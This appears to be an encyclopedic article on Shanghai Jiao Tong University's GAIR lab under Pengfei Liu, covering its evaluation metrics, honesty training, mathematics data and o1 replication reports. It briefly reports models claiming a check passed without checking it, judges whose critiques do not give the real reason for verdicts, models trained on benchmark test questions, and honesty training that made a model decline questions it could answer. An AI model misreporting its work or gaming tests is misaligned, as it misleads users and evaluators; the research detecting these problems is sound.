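# The Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University: its founding and research under Pengfei Liu

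## Pengfei Liu's earlier work and the founding of the lab

The Generative AI Research Lab (GAIR) at Shanghai Jiao Tong University (SJTU) studies large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Pengfei Liu, an associate professor at the university, leads the lab. It is known mainly for two projects. In October 2024 it began publishing reports on its ongoing attempt to reproduce o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. In February 2025 it released LIMO, a project in which it trained a model to solve hard mathematics problems using very few worked examples. The lab also builds tests for language models and, more recently, agents, which are models that act over many steps using tools such as a web browser. It now describes itself as part of the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII), a state-backed institution that opened in September 2024.

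GAIR is also the name of a conference run by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone. Pengfei Liu's entry in dblp, the main bibliography of computer science, is labelled *Pengfei Liu 0003* because other researchers share his name. Even that entry seems to mix two people. Along with papers on written text, it lists several on Cantonese speech and pronunciation, with Helen Meng as a co-author. Apart from the name Pengfei Liu, these have no authors in common with Liu's papers from the same years, so a namesake probably wrote them.

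A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Developers first train it to do this on an enormous body of text, a stage called pre-training that produces a base model. A base model can continue a text, but it hasn't been trained on particular tasks or on how to behave. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train it further on example questions paired with answers worth imitating. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts, and rewarding the good ones makes similar attempts more likely. Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers and users intend, for example helpfully, honestly and safely, and developers use both SFT and RL for it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with an agreed way of marking, which lets researchers compare models.

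### Judging what a machine writes

Liu worked at Fudan University in Shanghai, in its key laboratory of intelligent information processing, before becoming a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Language Technologies Institute in Pittsburgh. His GitHub profile still lists the Pittsburgh post as his current job. Much of his work there, often with Carnegie Mellon researcher Graham Neubig, dealt with how to judge the quality of a machine's output without paying people to read all of it.

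The field usually compared systems on a leaderboard, a public table that ranks them by a single accuracy figure. In *ExplainaBoard*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2021) objected that this gives a one-dimensional picture. Suppose two programs that pick out names in news articles both score 90 percent. One may fail mainly on long company names and the other on names missing from its training data, and a developer needs to know which in order to improve either program. ExplainaBoard kept the ranking and added tools for finding a system's strengths and weaknesses. At publication it covered more than 400 systems, 50 datasets, 40 languages and 12 tasks, and the team released the code so others could analyse their own systems offline.

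A leaderboard still needs a score for each answer, and for free text that is the hard part. A summary or a translation has no single correct wording, so a method that counts the words it shares with a human-written reference will punish a good paraphrase. Yuan and Neubig (2021), in *BARTScore*, a paper with Liu as third author, proposed to treat judging as a form of writing. They gave the reference to BART, a pre-trained model that takes in one text and produces another, and measured how likely BART would have been to write the candidate text itself. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022), a later paper on the same problem, sets out the formula:

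$$\text{BARTScore} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, r)$$

Here *r* is the reference, *y_t* is the candidate's token number *t*, and *N* is the number of tokens in the candidate. *p* is the probability that BART, with its trained parameters θ, assigns to that token given the reference and the candidate's earlier tokens. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so scores are negative, and a score closer to zero is better. Averaging keeps a text from scoring lower merely because it is long.

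In an example with invented numbers, the reference is "The meeting has moved from Monday to Thursday" and the candidate is "The meeting is on Thursday". BART gives the candidate's five words the probabilities 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Their natural logarithms add up to about −3.04, and dividing by five gives a score of −0.61. If the last word were "Tuesday" instead, the first four probabilities would stay the same, but BART would give "Tuesday" only 0.01 because the reference contains "Thursday". The score would drop to −1.43, more than doubling the penalty without a handwritten rule about days of the week.

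The comparison can also run in other directions, such as scoring a summary against its source document to test whether it is faithful. A weakness is that the method measures probability rather than quality. "The meeting is on the day before Friday" is correct, but BART would give it a lower score because the wording is unusual.

*GPTScore* (2023), which Liu wrote with Fu, Ng and colleagues, applied the idea to larger models of the GPT family. These models can follow written instructions, so a user can specify which quality to judge, such as fluency or accuracy, and use the probability of the text under that instruction as the score. To judge a different quality, the user changes the instruction, whereas BARTScore needed a different set-up for each kind of judgement.

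### From prompts to data

Liu's best-known paper from these years is probably a survey, *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2021). It describes a change in how researchers use language models. In the older approach, they trained a model for each task to predict a label *y* directly from an input *x*. In the newer one, they rewrite the task as a text with a gap and let the model fill it.

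To classify a film review that reads "The plot went nowhere", a researcher can add the template "All in all, it was a ___ film." A language model will give "dull" a higher probability than "great" in the blank, and a simple rule then turns "dull" into the label "negative". The model may never have seen a labelled film review, but it has learned how people write about films from pre-training, so the method can work with few labelled examples or none. The researcher's work is mainly to choose the model, the wording of the prompt and the way of tuning them. The survey gave this approach a common vocabulary and sorted the existing work into types. Like BARTScore, the approach derives a judgement from the probabilities a model gives to words.

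In June 2022 Weizhe Yuan, by then a regular co-author, and Liu followed with *reStructured Pre-training*. They treated pre-training as storing data in a model and prompting as retrieving it. The form of the stored data therefore matters a great deal, and they argued for reorganising raw text before training so that its useful information is easier to retrieve. Liu kept teaching this view, and the opening slides of his SJTU course on language models, *引言* ("Introduction"), label pre-training "data storage" and prompting "data reading". With this paper, Liu's focus moved from evaluating model outputs to preparing training data, and the lab's later work on small, carefully chosen training sets starts from the same conviction.

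### The lab's first traces

An undated Shanghai Jiao Tong University staff page, *Pengfei Liu*, lists Liu in the university's Qingyuan Institute, with pre-training, text generation and evaluation as his research fields. He had moved there by July 2023.

GAIR's public pages give no founding date, so it has to be inferred from the lab's papers and code. The earliest trace is *FACTOOL*, a July 2023 paper on a tool for catching factual errors in chatbot answers. Chern, Chern and colleagues (2023) published its code under the account name GAIR-NLP, which the lab still uses. The paper does not list GAIR as an affiliation, though. It lists Liu under SJTU and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a separate research institute. A demonstration of the tool on GAIR's page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, is dated 23 August 2023. The name was therefore probably in use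 by the summer of 2023, but an account name on a code site doesn't show when, or whether, the university formally recognised the group.

The FacTool paper also suggests how the lab began. Of its nine authors, only Liu and Kehua Feng gave SJTU as an affiliation. Three, including Neubig, were at Carnegie Mellon, and the other four were at New York University, Meta, City University of Hong Kong and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Yuan, who was at Carnegie Mellon when he wrote BARTScore, was the one at New York University. Liu was still working with people he knew from Pittsburgh, and the early lab was partly a new name for an existing group of collaborators. Yuan and Steffi Chern, another FacTool author, are still on the lab's Hugging Face member list, which now has 39 accounts. The list is a rough guide to the lab's size, since people may stay on it after they leave.

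The lab's public mission statement is a single line on its GitHub page, which holds 43 collections of code and data. It describes a group focused on generative AI research, within SII and "with joint effort from SJTU". Liu's course, CS2916, shows more about what he wants students to learn. It ran in February 2024 and February 2025, according to a timeline in the slides that also lists similar courses at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. The course covers topics from the Transformer (the network design that nearly all language models use) through pre-training, fine-tuning and RL to evaluation and agents. Specialists from companies including ByteDance, MiniMax and Huawei give guest lectures because, Liu explains, the material is too new and too broad for one teacher.

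The first assignment is titled "Build Your Own o1". Students construct their own training data, fine-tune a model on it and evaluate the result, which is roughly what the lab had set out to do in public a few months earlier. For the second, they work on an open research problem and present it. The course also aims to teach students to "write" and "tell" a story, and the lab's own reports likewise use narrative titles and running commentary. Liu also warns the class that methods for evaluating and controlling language models lag behind the models themselves, and he gives as an example the reliability of generated text, which was his subject in Pittsburgh.

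### Joining the Shanghai Innovation Institute

Zhuang reports in *Shanghai tests new model to train AI scientist-entrepreneurs* that the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII) is a joint project of China's Ministry of Education and the city of Shanghai. It selects doctoral students through boot camps that it runs with 31 universities. Graduates receive a degree from their home university and a certificate from SII, so the institute supplements the existing universities rather than replacing them. A collection of press reports on the institute's website dates its formal founding to September 2024.

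The institute grew quickly. In *Young minds, bold dreams*, Yang (2025) counted 81 full-time tutors with an average age of 36, and nearly 800 students after one year, including 261 with places for the 2026 academic year. According to Shanghai Observer's *Shanghai Innovation Institute draws 800 doctoral students in first year* (2025), the programme has no compulsory semesters, minimum length or final examinations, and students can lead research projects themselves. The institute also pushes its staff towards business. A report by the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality put company donations and funding at 500 million yuan (about 70 million US dollars) and listed ten start-ups by staff and students, which had raised nearly another 500 million yuan from investors. By July 2026 the number of start-ups had risen to 26.

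The second part of the lab's o1 report, from November 2024, lists SII as an affiliation, but the first part, from October, does not. That puts the start of the connection within about two months of the institute's opening. Liu told Yang that he had spent 350 days at the institute in its first year.

How far the lab has moved is less clear, because GAIR and the Shanghai Innovation Institute (SII) describe their relationship differently. GAIR calls itself part of SII, and in its research news from late 2025, SII presents "Liu Pengfei's team" as its own. But in March 2026, SII credited a data-cleaning project to researchers from SII, a company and "Shanghai Jiao Tong University's GAIR team", as if the lab still belonged to the university. Most likely, GAIR is a single group that belongs to both institutions, which fits with SII's students taking their degrees elsewhere.

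In practical terms, the lab gained resources. Training language models takes large numbers of specialised chips, which few university groups can afford, and SII has built its own computing centre with support from national ministries and the city. Liu named the institute's generous resources as one of three lucky circumstances behind the team's work, along with the AI boom and SII's way of operating. Yang gives no figure for GAIR's share, so it is unclear how much of the lab's later output depended on it.

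SII's vice dean, Qiao Yu, told Yang that the institute judges success by downloads, user numbers and effects on industry as well as academic influence. Yang uses similar measures for Liu's team, reporting more than 5,700 stars on GitHub (a star is a user's bookmark) and over 100,000 downloads. Zheng (2025), in *Shanghai Innovation Institute marks first anniversary with AI innovations*, repeats the institute's statement that a system from the team can discover over 100 new network designs in two days, while human experts need an average of 2,000 hours for one. The stars and downloads are decent evidence that other people wanted to try the lab's work. The comparison with human experts is much weaker evidence, because neither Yang nor Zheng explains what counted as a discovery or where the 2,000-hour figure came from.

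## Evaluation, alignment and mathematics, 2023 to mid-2024

GAIR's first papers continued Liu's work in Pittsburgh on evaluating machine-written text. By the end of 2023 the lab was also training models to change how they behave, and it had begun working on mathematics, where a program can often check an answer without a human reader. Nearly all the models in these papers are now obsolete, so their scores don't show what today's models can do.

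### Checking facts with tools

A score like BARTScore's may miss a false sentence, because a false sentence can still be highly probable. Chern and colleagues' fact-checking tool, FacTool, uses outside evidence instead. A language model extracts the separate claims from an answer and turns each one into queries. FacTool sends the queries to a tool, collects the results, and labels the claim true or false.

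FacTool uses different tools for different tasks. For general knowledge, ChatGPT splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words and writes two Google searches for each, and then a language model uses the search results to judge whether each claim is true. For mathematics, FacTool turns each calculation, such as 30 / 3 = 10, into a line of Python and runs it. It looks up scientific references in Google Scholar and compares title, year and authors. Code is harder to check because there may be nothing to compare it with, so the language model writes three test inputs and three solutions, and FacTool takes the majority output for each input as correct.

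The team gave GPT-4 the same claims to check, with three worked examples but no tools, and compared its results with FacTool's. The last two columns give the percentage of claims each labelled correctly.

| Task | Claims | Claims that were true | GPT-4 without tools | FacTool with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 233 | 76% | 79.8% | 84.1% |
| Code | 164 | 66% | 77.4% | 89.0% |
| Mathematics | 284 | 87% | 92.6% | 98.2% |
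| Scientific references | 186 | 18% | 44.8% | 98.4% |

FacTool's gain on references is very large. Only 33 of the 186 references in the ChatGPT answers being tested were correct, and GPT-4 without tools accepted most of the false ones. The gain on general knowledge is much less impressive, since a checker that called every claim true would have scored 76 percent. FacTool scored 74.3 percent, below that baseline, when it used ChatGPT instead of GPT-4. ChatGPT sometimes had the right evidence and misread it. For example, it rejected the claim that modern fortune cookies were invented in the United States on the grounds that a man in San Francisco had created them.

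FacTool's mathematics check covers arithmetic but not reasoning. In one problem, every second glass cost 60 percent of the full price, but ChatGPT's solution multiplied the total number of glasses by the full price. The multiplication was correct, so FacTool missed the error. It labelled 98 percent of individual calculations correctly but only 78 percent of whole solutions.

Chern and colleagues also used FacTool to rank five chatbots on 60 prompts. GPT-4 came first, with about 76 percent of its claims correct after weighting by task, and the open model Vicuna-13B came last with 50 percent. This ranking is weak evidence because GPT-4 also checked the claims, and the team treated its verdicts as correct.

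The basic design is still in use. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of newer judging systems, lists tool use among their main mechanisms for much the same reason, which is that a model limited to the text it is given can't retrieve missing evidence.

### Auto-J, a judge that writes critiques

Many requests, such as one for an email to the user's family, have no factual answer to check, so someone has to judge which of two drafts is better. Researchers in 2023 often used GPT-4 for this, but that cost money, and OpenAI could change the model at any time. In *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, first posted in October 2023, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained an open model called Auto-J to make these judgments. They started from the chat version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network).

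The team first divided user requests into 58 scenarios, such as planning, summarising and writing code, and wrote 332 criteria for judging the answers. A written plan, for example, should be clear and feasible. They then took pairs of chatbot answers from public datasets in which people had already marked the better answer, gave GPT-4 the criteria, and had it write a comparison of each pair. They discarded every example where GPT-4's choice differed from the human one, which left 3,436 comparisons.

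Auto-J also had to assess single answers, but the criteria made GPT-4's critiques of these too rigid. The team therefore had GPT-4 write one critique with the criteria and one without, then merge them and add a rating. They collected 960 of these merged critiques.

During training, the team left the criteria out of Auto-J's input, so the model had to learn them from the critiques. When the criteria were included, the model tended to paraphrase them. The team also showed it every pair of answers in both orders, since models often favour an answer because of its position.

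The main test had 1,392 pairs of responses, and people had labelled which response in each pair was better or whether they tied. A judge got credit for a pair only if it matched the human label both before and after the responses were swapped, so random guessing would succeed about one time in nine. Auto-J matched the human label on 54.8 percent of pairs, compared with 61.9 percent for GPT-4 and 42.7 percent for ChatGPT. This was a strong result for a small open model, though Auto-J still failed on almost half the pairs.

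Auto-J's critiques also did well. Four graduate students compared them with GPT-4's on 232 answers and preferred Auto-J's 46 percent of the time and GPT-4's 36 percent, with the rest tied. But a version trained to give only the verdict agreed with people just as often, 55.0 percent of the time. Writing a critique therefore didn't make the verdict more accurate, and readers can't assume that the critique gives the real reason for the verdict. In one of the paper's examples, for instance, Auto-J faulted a grilled salmon recipe for lacking specific cooking times, then quoted the recipe's cooking times in the next sentence.

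The lab later applied the approach to safety in Liu, Zheng and colleagues' *SAFETY-J* (2024). Auto-J learned by distillation, training on the output of a stronger model. *J4R* (2025) notes that researchers have more recently trained critic models with reinforcement learning. Judges also face harder material as the models they assess improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025), a judge trained on weaker models' mathematics answers was consistently right on 58.5 percent of new pairs from weaker models and 55.3 percent of pairs from stronger ones. An untrained judge's accuracy fell by about as much, so the stronger models' answers may be harder to tell apart.

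### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

In December 2023, Yang, Chern and colleagues tried in *Alignment for Honesty* to stop models from making up answers, rather than have a judge catch them afterwards. Drawing on Confucius, they defined an honest model as one that answers the questions it knows the answers to and admits when it doesn't know.

They define this with two values, *k* and *c*. For a question *x*, *k* is 1 if the model knows the answer and −1 if it doesn't. For its response *y*, *c* is 1 if the response is correct, 0 if it is wrong and −1 if the model declines to answer. The response counts as honest when *k* × *c* = 1, which happens only if the model knows the answer and gives it correctly, or doesn't know and declines.

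To measure the effect of training, they compared the model's responses to the same questions before and after:

$$\text{prudence} = \frac{N_{u\to d}}{N_{u\to d}+N_{u\to w}} \qquad \text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{N_{c\to d}}{N_{c}}$$

$$\text{honesty} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{prudence} + 1 - \text{over-conservativeness}\right)$$

Here *u* marks questions the model did not answer correctly before training, and *c* marks questions it did. *N* with *u→d* is the number of *u* questions it declines after training, and *N* with *u→w* is the number it gets wrong. *N* with *c* is the total number of *c* questions, and *N* with *c→d* is the number of those it declines after training.

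In an example with invented counts, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly before training. After training, it declines 24 of those 40, gets 12 wrong and answers 4 correctly. Prudence leaves out the 4 new correct answers, so it is 24 / (24 + 12), or 67 percent. Of the 60 questions it originally got right, the model now declines 6, gets 3 wrong and answers 51 correctly. Over-conservativeness is 6 / 60, or 10 percent. The honesty score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness, (0.67 + 0.90) / 2, or 78 percent. Accuracy falls from 60 to 55 percent, but the honesty score does not measure this, so the team reported accuracy separately.

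A model that never declines to answer gets an honesty score of 50 percent, as does one that always declines, so scores are best read by how far they are above 50.

*k* is hard to determine because nobody can directly observe what a model knows, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from the model's behaviour. They had the model answer 8,000 general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset ten times each. In the simplest method, a question counted as known if at least one of the ten answers was correct. They then trained the model on its own correct answers to known questions and on a polite refusal for the rest. A second method added a statement of confidence to the known answers, such as being about 90 percent sure. A third, called Multisample, used all ten responses but replaced each wrong one with a refusal, so a question that the model got right nine times produced nine answers and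 one refusal.

On new TriviaQA questions, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model initially scored 50 percent for honesty and 73.7 percent for accuracy. A prompt telling it that it could decline to answer raised honesty to 60.6 percent but lowered accuracy to 64.7 percent. The Multisample method reached the highest honesty score, 75.9 percent, with 68.9 percent accuracy. The method with confidence expressed in words perhaps had the better balance, with 74.1 percent honesty and 73.3 percent accuracy. Ratings of general helpfulness by GPT-4 and the lab's own Auto-J barely changed.

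The training also generalized beyond trivia questions. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which Llama 2 could not have known, Multisample's prudence was 86 percent. But on a different set of ordinary questions, it declined to answer 24 percent of the ones it had previously answered correctly.

As a control, the team trained another copy of the model on the same questions but supplied the correct answers even where the model didn't know them, as developers commonly do in SFT. On questions that the original model could answer, this copy's accuracy fell from 100 to 87.7 percent. Yang and colleagues suspect that training a model to give answers beyond its knowledge also teaches it to make things up.

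Their estimate of what a model knows can be wrong. A model may guess correctly, or know a fact but fail to produce it when a question is worded unusually. If it has learned a falsehood from its training text, repeating it is honest in the ordinary sense, but the score counts it as a failure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that, on general-knowledge questions, a wrong answer is more likely to be an invention than a false belief. They also leave out deliberate lying. Their scores are therefore best read as measuring whether a model declines to answer at the right times, which is narrower than honesty.

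The lab broadened its work on honesty in June 2024 with *BeHonest*, a benchmark that tests whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, avoid deceit and give consistent answers. Researchers had mostly studied these behaviours separately.

### Mathematics and the quality of data

Two problem sets dominated this work. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder ones from competitions. Chern, Zou and colleagues (2023) released the Abel models, which learned mathematics through supervised fine-tuning alone, using carefully prepared solutions. The largest, with 70 billion parameters, scored 83.6 percent on GSM8K and 28.3 percent on MATH. These were the best results at the time for an open model without tools, though GPT-4 scored 92.0 and 42.5 percent. Current models solve nearly all the problems in both sets.

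*ReAlign* (February 2024) kept existing training questions and had a language model rewrite the answers in a format suited to each task. This alone raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's score on GSM8K from 46.8 to 56.6 percent.

In *MathPile*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the same concern for quality to pre-training, where developers usually want as much text as they can get. They reduced 2.2 terabytes of raw data to 29 gigabytes, about 9.5 billion tokens. The text came from arXiv research papers, textbooks, Wikipedia, the proof collection ProofWiki, the question site StackExchange and other web pages. From StackExchange they generally kept only questions and answers that users had rated highly. They identified mathematical web pages by looking for common commands in LaTeX, the system mathematicians use to typeset formulas.

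Much of the cleaning involved adapting standard tools to mathematics. A common filter drops pages that a language detector scores below 50 percent for English. Pages full of symbols often fail this test even when the words are English, so the team lowered the threshold to 10 percent for Wikipedia and StackExchange and 30 percent for arXiv. Other rules removed login prompts, very short documents and pages that were mostly bullet points. The team then searched for near-copies by comparing overlapping five-word sequences. They found almost 84,000 in Wikipedia alone, largely because their download included several old versions of the same entries.

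They also searched their collection for questions from six benchmarks, and removed 23 from MATH and two from MMLU-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions. The same search in OpenWebMath, a rival collection, found at least 195 from MATH and 65 from MMLU-STEM.

To test the data, Wang and colleagues continued pre-training Mistral-7B, an open model, on parts of the corpus. Training on the full raw Wikipedia download cut the model's GSM8K score from 47.4 to 32.3 percent, while training on the cleaned version, less than a tenth of the size, raised it from the original 47.4 to 50.0 percent. Training on textbooks also improved its results on all six mathematics tests.

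The evidence for MathPile as a whole is much weaker. Research papers make up 88 percent of its tokens, and training on a sample of them lowered scores on four of the six tests, with MATH falling from 10.1 to 7.5 percent. The team suggests that research papers contain a different kind of mathematics from the tests. Training on a mixture of textbooks, Wikipedia, StackExchange and web pages gave worse results than textbooks alone on five of the six. The team did not extensively test the complete corpus because it lacked the computing power. Most of the texts gathered for the textbook part were also machine-written. Before removing duplicates, the team had 3,889 of these and 874 human-written textbooks and sets of lecture notes.

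All these scores are based only on final answers. *ReasonEval*, from April 2024, scored each step of a solution for validity and redundancy, and found that a model could get more answers right without reasoning any better.

### Detecting leaked test questions

The MathPile team could search its training text for test questions, but most developers keep theirs secret. So in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs in a model's behaviour that it had been trained on test questions.

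They used two measures. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns high probability to the text. For n-gram accuracy, a more direct measure, the program joins a question to its answer, cuts the text at five random points, and has the model continue from each one. It then counts how often the next few tokens, usually five, match the original exactly.

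A good model may find a problem predictable without having seen it, so the team needed a comparison. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrased versions of each benchmark, keeping the structure and difficulty of the problems. If a model has memorised the original wording, it should do noticeably worse on the paraphrases. For n-gram accuracy, the relative drop is

$$\delta = \frac{M_{\text{original}} - M_{\text{paraphrase}}}{M_{\text{original}}} \times 100\%$$

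In the paper's example, a model scores 38.47 percent on the original training questions and 21.52 percent on the paraphrases, so δ is 44.06 percent. The team also calculated δ for the test questions and subtracted it from the training figure. Because both sets were paraphrased in the same way, the subtraction also cancels much of any bias from ChatGPT's style. A large positive result suggests that the model's training data included the training questions, and a clearly negative one suggests that it included the test questions.

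The researchers checked the method by training Mistral-7B on 1,000 benchmark problems and comparing its results on these with its results on 1,000 it had not seen. The gap between the two sets was close to zero without this training and widened after it.

Xu and colleagues then examined 31 models on GSM8K and MATH, and concluded that about half might have trained on the benchmarks' training questions. Llama and Mistral-7B showed almost no sign of this, while Aquila2, Qwen and most of the InternLM-2 models ranked high for it. Using these questions is not necessarily cheating, since benchmarks provide them for developers to train on, and OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-4 trained on those from GSM8K and MATH. Xu and colleagues objected that undisclosed use makes comparisons between models unfair.

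Training on the test questions is more serious. Qwen-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, correctly completed all five passages for 223 GSM8K training examples, 67 MATH training examples and 25 MATH test examples. The team sampled up to 3,000 questions from each set, so the 25 are less than 1 percent of the MATH test questions sampled. They are good evidence that the model's training data included some test material, but they can't explain much of its score. The study did not measure how many points any model gained from leakage.

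The method also misses a lot of leakage, so a low result doesn't show that a model is free of it. If a model has seen both the training and the test questions, the two drops cancel out. Changes of format can hide leakage too. Aquila2's developers had accidentally trained it on the GSM8K test set, but the 34-billion-parameter version failed the exact match because it wrote "The answer is" where the original has a row of hash signs.

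Xu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "Benchmark Transparency Card" listing which benchmarks they had trained on. *CodeMMLU* (2024), from another group, applied their measure, n-gram accuracy, to tests of programming knowledge. Contamination also became an issue in judging later reasoning results.

In June 2024 the lab released *OlympicArena*, a test meant to be harder than existing ones. It has 11,163 problems in Chinese and English, some with images, from 62 competitions across seven subjects. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 40 percent, but reasoning models soon surpassed that score. The lab later reused the problems, along with data from Abel, in its o1 project.

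In July 2024 *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* presented a method for improving a model when no stronger one was available to teach it. The model first trained on a small selection of a weaker model's solutions, then learned from contrasts between solutions that were probably right and ones that were probably wrong. This improved Llama 2 70B on GSM8K and MATH. In a further test on OlympicArena, Llama 3 8B successfully supervised Llama 3 70B.

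## The attempt to replicate OpenAI's o1, September 2024 to January 2025

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1. OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported results on AIME, a US contest for strong high-school students whose two yearly papers contain 30 problems between them. GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the 2024 problems on average, while the full o1 model solved 74 percent. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason about each problem.

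OpenAI said it had trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning but published little else about the training. It also hid most of the model's reasoning. Users saw only a summary, and developers had to pay for reasoning tokens they couldn't read, which Simon Willison called frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI explained that it wanted to monitor the unaltered reasoning for things like signs that a model was manipulating a user, so it couldn't also train that reasoning to be presentable. It also cited competitive advantage.

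OpenAI had released only a few complete examples of o1's reasoning. A GAIR team analysed eight of them, each from a different subject. The mathematics example ran to 18,751 tokens and the English comprehension example to 757. The team concluded that harder problems need longer reasoning, which is plausible but hard to establish from eight examples. They also noticed that words such as "wait" and "alternatively" often marked a correction or a change of plan. They called a long chain of reasoning that includes checking, reflection and backtracking a "long thought", and set out to train a model to produce it.

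### A report on work in progress

*O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li et al., 2024), the first of three reports, covers 12 September to 8 October 2024. The students worked through China's National Day holiday to finish it. They wrote that their goal was to publish their attempts as they went along, not to match o1. They wanted to include the failures so that other groups would not have to repeat them.

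The team argued for this format on the grounds that large AI projects now often take six months or more, during which other researchers learn nothing from the work and the team's members get little recognition for it. Conventional papers also tend to leave out what went wrong. The team hoped that a full record of research, including its dead ends, could one day help train AI systems to do science.

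Part 1 only partly lives up to this. It describes four ways of building long thoughts but gives test scores for only one, and it mentions that an early version worked poorly without giving figures. The four were:

- **Tree search:** a program explores many possible solution steps, and a reward model scores them.
- **A propose-critique loop:** the model itself chooses whether to continue, reflect, backtrack or stop.
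- **Two models in debate:** one model reasons, and the other criticises it and tells it when to go back.
- **Human annotation:** people write down everything they try while solving a problem, and a language model expands their notes.

### How journey learning works

Qin and colleagues call ordinary supervised fine-tuning "shortcut learning" because the model trains only on direct, correct solutions. Their alternative, journey learning, trains the model on whole attempts, including the mistakes and corrections. The tree-search version of the method has five stages.

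The first is to build a tree of solution steps. The team fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on data from Abel, the lab's earlier mathematics project. Abel's solutions consist of numbered lines, so the model learned to write one step per line. Given a problem, it writes several possible first steps, then several continuations of each, and so on until the branches reach final answers.

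The second stage, scoring the steps, happens while the tree is growing. With three continuations per step, the tenth level alone would contain 3¹⁰, or 59,049, steps, so the team kept only the best few at each level. Keeping three, for example, would limit a ten-level tree to 90 steps at most. Choosing the best steps requires a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and not only the final answer. The team first used Math-Shepherd, an open model that estimates the probability that a step is correct, but it performed poorly on difficult problems. They then switched to o1-mini, a smaller model in OpenAI's o1 series, which labelled steps right or wrong. In one comparison, o1-mini scored 0.855 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, and Math-Shepherd scored 0.734.

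In the third stage, a program finds a path through the tree from the problem to a correct answer. This path alone would be the shortcut solution. To produce the journey, the program follows the same path but sometimes takes a wrong branch, continues to a wrong answer, and returns to the last good step. A limit on the number of detours keeps the text from growing too long.

The fourth stage adds reflections by inserting the reward model's explanation of the error at each wrong step. Models trained on these drafts did poorly, so the team had GPT-4o rewrite the drafts to flow smoothly while keeping the mistakes and corrections. The fifth stage is supervised fine-tuning on the rewritten drafts.

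Part 1 therefore relied on OpenAI's models for two of the hardest tasks in the process, judging the steps and writing the final text, which made it less independent of OpenAI than "replicating o1 from scratch" might suggest.

One of the trained model's solutions shows the behaviour the team wanted. The problem gives this equation and asks for *a* + *b*:

$$(3t^2+5t+a)(4t^2+bt-2)=12t^4+26t^3-8t^2-16t+6$$

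The model multiplies out the left side and compares it with the right, one power of *t* at a time. The *t*³ terms give 3*b* + 20 = 26, so *b* = 2. The *t*² terms give −6 + 5*b* + 4*a* = −8, so 4*a* = −12. The model makes an arithmetic error, writing 4*a* = −14, and gets *a* = −3.5.

It then tests this value on the *t* terms, where −10 + *ab* should equal −16. The left side is −17, but the model writes that the equation holds. Next it tries the constant terms, where −2*a* should equal 6, and gets 7. This time it writes "Wait a second", solves −2*a* = 6 to get *a* = −3, and gives the correct answer, −1.

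The model never found its original error or noticed that it had accepted a false check. It recovered because the problem included another equation to test against. The example shows useful self-correction, but a model may write "this checks" without having checked anything.

### What Part 1 measured

The team fine-tuned one version of DeepSeekMath-7B on 120,000 examples from Abel and another on 6,998 correct solutions from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset with step-by-step labels. They then trained one copy of each version on 327 long thoughts and another copy on 327 shortcut solutions from the same trees. They tested the models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

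| Training | Starting from Abel | Starting from PRM800K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| With 327 shortcut solutions | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| With 327 long thoughts | 47.0% | 42.8% |
| With long thoughts, then preference training | 47.2% | 44.0% |

Journey learning beat shortcut learning by 8.4 points from one starting model and 8.0 from the other, or about 40 problems each time. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, especially since it appeared with both models. The improvement is impressive for 327 examples. The last row shows the results of adding a stage in which the model learned from pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers, which made little difference.

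However, the comparison does not show that the wrong turns caused the gain. The long thoughts were also longer and more detailed than the shortcut solutions, and Part 1 describes rewriting by GPT-4o only for the long thoughts. Rewriting alone can raise scores, as GAIR had found in its ReAlign project. A fairer control would have been error-free solutions of equal length, also rewritten by GPT-4o.

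The scores were also far below o1-preview's 85.5 percent on the same test. In the abstract, Qin and colleagues call journey learning the most crucial part of o1's technology that they had "successfully decoded". Later in the report, they say that their account of how o1's long thoughts work is a hypothesis they don't have enough evidence to verify. The later statement is right, because they measured an improvement in a small model and could not observe how OpenAI had trained o1. They also claim that journey learning makes models more secure and easier to constrain ethically, but they test neither claim in Part 1.

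### Part 2 and the case for distillation

In November 2024, Huang, Zou and colleagues published the second report, *O1 Replication Journey – Part 2*, which used a much easier method, distillation. They gave hard problems to OpenAI's o1 through its paid interface, prompted it to write out long thoughts, and trained another model on those thoughts. They needed careful prompts because OpenAI restricted access to o1's original reasoning.

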